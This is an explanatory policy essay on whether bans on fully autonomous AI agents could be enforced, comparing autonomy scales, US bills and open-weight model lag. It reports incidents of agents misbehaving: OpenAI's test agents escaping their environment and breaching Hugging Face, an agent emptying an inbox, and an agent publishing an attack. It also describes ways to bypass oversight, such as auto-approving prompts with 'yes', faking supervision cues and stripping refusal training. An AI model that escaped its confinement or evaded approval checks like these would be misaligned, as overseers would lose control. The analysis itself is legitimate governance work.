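Some researchers think nobody should build agents that escape human control, however reliable the agents become. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues made this case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in February 2025 and revised the paper that October. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* took the same position in July 2025. Members of the US Congress have since proposed several bills on agents, most of which regulate something other than autonomy. Whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomy depends first on what it prohibits.

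### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, divide AI systems into five levels according to how much of a program the model controls:

| Level | What the model does | Example code | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect the program's course | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human |
| Router | Chooses between paths | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Human decides how, system decides when |
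| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its inputs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Human decides what, system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Human decides which functions exist, system decides the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System |

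"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" argues that people take on more risk as they hand over more control. The paper lists 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, drawn from marketing material, surveys, case studies and news articles, and considers how more autonomy would affect each one. It marks nine as facing more risk and expects possible benefits as well for the other five, which include efficiency and equity.

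"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" treats safety as the main concern. An agent could combine steps that each look harmless into something harmful, or devise a process that gets around a guardrail. The paper argues that at the first four of its five levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with third parties. At the fifth level, an agent that writes its own code could create a breach that no developer foresaw.

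The argument relies on plausible examples rather than measured accident rates. It supports caution at every level of autonomy better than it supports a ban on the highest level. Codex writes its own commands, but its sandbox can still block network access. The breach at Hugging Face showed that such barriers can fail, but an agent limited to a fixed set of tools can also do harm.

In the paper's historical example, from 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a good reason for a different remedy, which is to require human confirmation before an irreversible action, whether or not the computer writes code.

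Mitchell and colleagues' recommendations are milder than their paper's title. They want developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override an agent, and find ways to verify that it can't exceed its limits. They favour semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, and propose no law or penalty. Some people hope that artificial general intelligence will solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over it too.

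### Whether a hundred-line agent counts

Under the table's wording, mini-SWE-agent is already a fully autonomous agent, because its model writes shell commands and the scaffold runs them. The standard agent in Hugging Face's own smolagents library also qualifies, because it writes each action as Python code. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their scale from a blog post about that library.

Claude Code also reaches the top level when a person approves every command, because the description doesn't mention approval. The last column is then wrong, since the person still has control. The scale conflates how much the user contributes with how much code the developer writes. A hundred-line agent has very little developer code but can still ask its user to approve every command.

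Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". If a container counts as a constraint, mini-SWE-agent is exempt when it runs on the benchmark but not when it runs without one on someone's laptop. OpenAI's isolated Navier–Stokes agents would probably be exempt too. If only a fixed list of functions counts as a constraint, every coding agent with a shell is fully autonomous, and their claim to find "no clear benefit" in such agents is hard to defend.

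The words "capable of" would also cause problems in a law. OpenAI meant the agents that broke into Hugging Face to stay inside a test environment, and a weaker model in the same scaffold might never have escaped. The same scaffold could therefore be legal with one model and prohibited with another, and its developer might find out only after an escape.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over directly.

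"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers, describing how an agent behaves. Other developers could use the certificates to assess the agent's risks or decide how to combine it with their own agents. The paper doesn't propose banning any level of autonomy.

The two scales can classify the same agent very differently:

| Set-up | Mitchell and colleagues' table | User's role in Feng and colleagues' scale |
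|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a person approving every command | Fully autonomous agent | Approver, or more involved |
| Codex, explaining a failed test overnight in a read-only sandbox | Fully autonomous agent | Observer |
| An unattended agent that can only read and delete email | Multi-step agent | Observer |

The user's role is a better guide to whether an agent runs unattended, but neither scale measures how much harm the agent could do. The Codex agent is at the top of both scales but can't change a file. The email agent falls below the top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but it could empty an inbox, as Summer Yue's agent did.

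A law based on the user's role would also have to specify that the user is a person. Feng and colleagues' definition lets one agent be another's user, so an agent that regularly consults a second agent could be assigned a low autonomy level with no human involved.

### Three American bills

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agents more access, under conditions. Large platforms would have to let users appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings for them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains the hope that independent agents could help people find good deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

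The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used a platform's special interface. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, but it or an approved certifier would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls this system a registry for trusted AI agents.

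The draft also sets out duties of loyalty and care. An agent must not benefit itself at its user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must keep records of its actions in real time, and it can't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. Contracts can't waive these duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the registry, and when setting fines it would count each affected user as a separate violation.

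None of this limits how long an agent may run or requires anyone to approve its purchases. The draft treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so an OpenClaw owner would have to register before the agent used one of the new interfaces. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, notes that the draft doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act as the user, as many open-source agents do.

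Warner introduced S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. If someone asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it chooses one far more expensive than they expected, the loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is about finding and controlling agents on an organisation's network. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported it on 3 September, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 9 September. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for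 the US government, to publish guidance on how to:

- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on a network;
- verify who built and operates each one;
- detect prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time.

Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the bill's safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, but for other organisations the standards would be guidance. Gottheimer therefore overstates the bill's reach when he says, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Lawler said the bill "isn't about stopping AI" and argued against a pause, which would do nothing about agents already running on a hospital's network.

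The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restricting autonomy, but only in the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Its sponsors, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), report that the bill would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" when they develop these models. They write that the centre could in practice ban fully automated AI research.

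The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This could affect ordinary agents more than the oversight rule, because liability would depend on what a model does, whether or not anyone was watching. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

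The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three proposals face a deadline, because this Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

### Limits on acting without a person

None of these bills bans autonomy itself. Senator Bernie Sanders has sought a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but this ban would limit a system's capabilities, not its operation without supervision. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on that proposal or on two other AI bills.

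Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions that include explicit consent. The rule could stop a bank from letting an unattended agent refuse loans, but not a programmer from letting one write code overnight.

Much of the current debate is about compensation for harm after it occurs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, though experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for one after recent incidents with agents.

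### What each proposal regulates

Two other American bills focus on the companies that supply models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut down the whole system, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Regulators could order a company to slow or suspend a model, depending on the threat.

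An employer or government department can also bar a particular tool from its own machines. A rule against installing OpenClaw on work laptops is easy to write because it needs no definition of autonomy. But staff can still use OpenClaw at home or install a different agent at work, so an organisation worried about unattended agents in general needs a broader rule. It also needs to know what is running on its network, which is the problem Gottheimer and Lawler's inventory is meant to solve.

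| What the rule covers | Examples |
|---|---|
| Developing a design | Mitchell and colleagues' position; human oversight of frontier development in the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Offering a product or service | Approval before release in the MONITOR Act; shutdown controls in the AI Kill Switch Act; developers' liability in the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Using an agent in a particular setting | Requirements for federal agencies and contractors in the Stop Rogue AI Act; the EU rule on automated decisions; an employer's ban on one tool |
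| The powers an agent has | Registration for access to large platforms in the AI AGENT Act; revocable access in the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards |

Only Mitchell and colleagues would rule out a general type of agent because of its autonomy. Under the three agent bills, a programmer could still publish a hundred-line loop with no approval prompt, and someone else could download it and leave it running overnight.

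## Which parts of an agent a ban could reach

A law could go further than any of these bills and forbid people from letting an agent act without approval. To enforce it, officials would need to control, or at least see, some part of the agent.

| Part | Who could replace it, and how fast | Who controls it | Would a breach be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Any programmer, in an afternoon | Whoever runs it | Not in private use |
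| Tools | Any programmer; most computers already have a shell | Whoever runs them | Only if a tool contacts someone else's system |
| Approval setting | Any user, in seconds | The user, or an employer that manages the computer | Sometimes, to the scaffold's maker |
| Scheduler | Any user, in minutes | The computer's owner, or a cloud company | Rarely |
| Capable model | A few companies, over months; anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours | The provider, or nobody once the weights are public | To the provider, but not on a private machine |
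| Computing power | Few can build it; anyone with money can rent it in minutes | Chip makers and cloud companies | The rental is visible, but usually not its purpose |
| Accounts and credentials | Minutes for an email address, longer for a bank account | The service that issues them | To the service, if it recognises an agent |

The loop, tools, approval setting and scheduler take almost no effort to replace. Even if a scaffold had no setting to turn off its approval prompt, a user could easily bypass the prompt. The Unix command "yes" repeatedly prints "y" for programs that ask for confirmation. It would approve every step if connected to a prompt like AutoGPT's, which accepts "y".

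Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies make their scaffolds depend on services that only the developer offers, so that a stolen copy would be of little use. This could protect a trade secret, but it wouldn't make scaffolds scarce while free ones do about as well on coding.

The other three parts usually involve a company that a law could regulate. A closed model runs on its provider's machines, so the provider receives every call. But the provider would have trouble telling supervised from unsupervised work, because approval happens on the user's computer. When Codex runs a command to print a README, OpenAI's servers receive the file's text whether or not a person approved the command. A reply within half a second suggests that nobody read the command, but preapproved commands return just as fast in a supervised session, and a script could delay the replies in an unsupervised one.

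An agent's accounts matter most for harm to other people. An agent confined to its owner's computer can delete the owner's files, but it needs an account to send email, submit code or spend money. The service that provides the account can suspend it without finding out which model or scaffold is using it. But each service controls only its own accounts, and Reid and colleagues point out that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority.

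### Nothing to buy or smuggle

Opponents of a ban can argue that its target is already widely available. The code is short and public, and thousands of people have copies. Changing one line removes the approval step. A person who does this at home leaves little trace, and a search of their computer would find the same program that other people use legally with approval switched on.

A ban would also mainly restrict the wrong people. The attackers described by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre already break the law by entering other people's systems, so making it a further offence to do so without approving each command would hardly deter them. A programmer who runs tests overnight would probably obey the ban and lose a useful tool.

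Even if people obeyed a ban, it might not add much oversight. Claude Code's users approve nearly every request, and someone who presses "y" without reading would still comply with a law requiring human approval. In Anthropic's experiment, a reviewing model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so a law that led companies to replace such a model with a person could make agents more dangerous. To avoid this, the law would have to require both, and people would still tire of the prompts.

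### Products, defaults and norms

Supporters can accept nearly all of this and still want the rule, because a law can change what most people do without stopping every hobbyist. Millions of people have set up Meta's Muse, and few of them would otherwise have written a loop and a cron entry. Meta and OpenAI have offices, customers and money to lose, so if the law required approval, both would have to redesign their always-on agents.

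Default settings have a real but limited effect, even on experts. Claude Code's users can switch off its permission prompts with one flag. Most interactive sessions in Anthropic's data still began with at least some prompts on, although many users had loosened them. People who don't program probably change their settings less often.

Small obstacles can also keep people from using something that is free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but that removing copies from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that developers take open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributes the gap to tooling rather than capability.

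A norm against a practice can be useful even when the practice is easy. Driving drunk is easy, and the police catch only some offenders, but the law still gives courts a clear standard after a crash, and many people obey it because it is the law. A rule on agents could work in the same way after an accident. But the police can stop drunk drivers on public roads before they hurt anyone, whereas an agent on a home computer is out of sight until it affects someone else.

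These replies make a good case for regulating products, but not for regulating autonomy in particular, since a law could just as well require companies to limit what their agents can spend or delete. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion article written after the Hugging Face breach, calls for enforceable limits on agents' authority, along with mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment.

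### How long a capable model stays scarce

If the loop is free, the scarce part of an agent may be a model that is reliable over long tasks. The evidence on scaffolds supports this, since the same hundred-line loop did badly with weak models and very well with strong ones. Only a few companies can train a model that reliable, so some people conclude that rules should apply to models. Whether they are right depends on how long a capable model stays under its developer's control.

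Open-weight models limit that time, and several groups have measured by how much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI has a similar index, and Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also compare models on hacking. *How far behind are open models?* is a broader comparison that uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

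| Comparison | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | the best at each date | 4 months |
| Mozilla, time horizons | trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
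| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | several | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | several | 8 to 10 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

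The larger lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. But the lag isn't always larger on private tests. On a private test of office work by Artificial Analysis, which evaluates models independently, Kimi K3 met 51% of the marking criteria and Claude Fable 5 met 56%. No other model met more than 43%.

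The evidence is thinner for long tasks, which are the ones that matter for unattended work. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. On short tasks, it had matched a newer model. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

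METR has measured few open models. The last one in its list of updates up to May 2026 is Kimi K2 Thinking, which it added in November 2025. According to louismegatron, a forum user who analysed METR's data, the newer version of the data set contains no Chinese models. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months therefore probably depends on very little direct evidence about recent open models.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic terminal tasks, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3.

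Kimi K3.1 Pro placed further back in a ranking based on more than 17,500 long agent sessions by ordinary users, coming first among open models but 13th overall. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) describes the ranking, which is based on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed shell commands.

### What a lag of months does to a rule

If time horizons double at a steady rate, a lag in months converts into a difference in task length:

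```
closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)
```

Mozilla's figures, a 4.4-month lag for open models and a 5.5-month doubling time for closed ones, imply that the best closed model's time horizon is 1.74 times that of the best open model. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is 1.8 for a three-month lag and 5.7 for a nine-month lag. If the best closed model can finish half of all tasks that take a person 40 hours, the best open model would have a horizon of about 22 hours with a three-month lag and 7 hours with a nine-month lag. Either horizon is long enough for many overnight jobs.

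Retries can narrow the gap further. Louismegatron argues that running a weaker open model twice can match a leading closed one. If the open model solves a task 30% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 51% of the time. Retrying works only if something recognises the successful attempt. In METR's results for GPT-5, failures also cluster on certain tasks, so the real gain would be smaller. But open models can be cheap enough to allow many attempts. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

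Suppose a law took effect in January 2027 and required human approval for agents using any model as capable as that month's best closed models. An equally capable open model would be available by about April on Raschka's figure for Kimi, but not until autumn on the estimate from private benchmarks. Anyone could then download a model covered by the law and run it unwatched. AISI says that once the weights are released, a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

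The law could also ban companies from releasing such weights. That would reach Amazon, but most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

A rule on models therefore gains time, which has some value because AISI regards the lag as a period in which defenders with the best closed models can prepare. Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months more recently, but *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an evaluation by the US government's AI testing centre that found the gap widening.

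Even a widening gap between closed and open models might not help a ban reach much routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies will pull ahead in some areas, perhaps by training on feedback from their users, while open models spread through repetitive automation. Nightly jobs are often repetitive, and last year's open model may be good enough for them.

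Regulators have more leverage than the lag alone suggests, because the most capable models need more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for a home computer. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below.

Most people who want a strong open model must therefore rent machines or pay a company that hosts it. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights. Hosts can keep records and refuse customers, as closed providers do. However, a customer can move to a host in another country.

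### The same skills with or without a supervisor

A model receives nearly the same text whether it is supervised or running alone, so it would be difficult to build one that can do long jobs only under supervision. The model requests a command, and its next prompt contains the command's output. That prompt usually doesn't show whether a person approved the command.

A developer could train the model to stop when its prompt includes a statement that nobody is there, but the scaffold's owner could then delete that statement or add a false one. A limit on the number of steps between user messages would also fail, because a program can write those messages. Nous Research's agent Hermes already inserts its scheduled instructions as ordinary user messages. With an open-weight model, the owner can also remove the training. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the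 weights.

A developer has a better chance of weakening an ability if it has its own subject matter, as hacking does. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Working without approval has no subject matter that a developer could leave out. It draws on planning, using tools and recovering from errors, which a model also needs for supervised work. As a model gets better at these, its supervisor has to step in less often.

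### One ban, three users

A simple ban might require a person to approve each command before an agent runs it. Its effect would depend heavily on who was running the agent.

OpenAI could fairly quickly make its Dots, which run in its own cloud, comply with a ban. An inspector could open an account, set an overnight task and check in the morning whether the agent had waited for approval. The company's records would show past breaches, and a court could fine the company. But a Dot monitoring an internet bill would have to ask permission before every check, which would defeat most of its purpose.

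OpenAI would probably ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each action, and a court would have to decide whether that satisfies the ban. Approving plans might be the better check, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. Foreign products would be harder to reach. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offers to "Deploy 24/7 AI agents in one click" in the menu on its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

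An employee's script is less visible to the government but fairly visible to the employer. Suppose a programmer has cron start Codex at seven each morning to list the previous day's code changes and flag risky ones. The cron entry is on a company computer, the model's use appears on a company bill, and the results go to colleagues. An employer facing a fine could search for such scripts and forbid them, but many would be harmless. This one only has to read files, so it could run in a sandbox that prevents any changes, yet it breaks the same rule as a script that edits a live database. To comply, the programmer could move the job to nine o'clock and approve each command at a desk, with no obvious gain in safety.

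The ban would have little effect on a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model. Qwen3.8-27B's 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, so the model fits on a good gaming graphics card. The hobbyist can run it with mini-SWE-agent, which has no approval prompt to remove. If the agent sorts files on the hobbyist's own computer, no company receives a request and no outsider has reason to investigate.

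For harder work, the hobbyist could rent eight GPUs overnight for around $430 at Spheron's November price. Kimi K3.1 Pro's page on Hugging Face lists one command to install the server software and another to start the model. The cloud company would have a record of the rental but probably not of what the agent did.

This changes once the hobbyist's agent posts on GitHub or sends email. The people affected can complain, and the service can close the account. An enforcer would still have to identify the owner and prove that nobody had approved the action. In the matplotlib case, the public record didn't show whether a person had told the agent to publish its attack. A rule that made owners responsible for whatever their agents do would remove the need to prove that nobody had approved the action.

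### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can accept that the loop is easy to write and that a law can bind a company. They disagree first about who causes the harm worth preventing. A rule for a few large companies would prevent much of that harm if it comes mainly from millions of people using popular products with careless settings, but would miss the people responsible if they are a small number of attackers. The known incidents include both kinds, as well as breaches by the AI companies' own test agents, and nobody has the figures to say which does the most damage.

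People disagree about what a delay is worth. Someone worried about attacks on hospitals may think that six months in which only defenders have the best models justifies a strict rule on releases, while someone who expects the same models to become public anyway may prefer to use those months to fix weak systems. The value of the delay depends partly on whether defenders use the time, and we can't learn that by measuring how long the delay lasts.

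The last disagreement is over whether people asked to approve an agent's actions will sometimes refuse for good reason, as a ban on unapproved action assumes. The evidence for this is poor when people approve single commands and better when they approve plans. A supporter of the ban could therefore revise the rule to require a person's consent for a purchase or a permanent deletion, but not for each step leading up to it.
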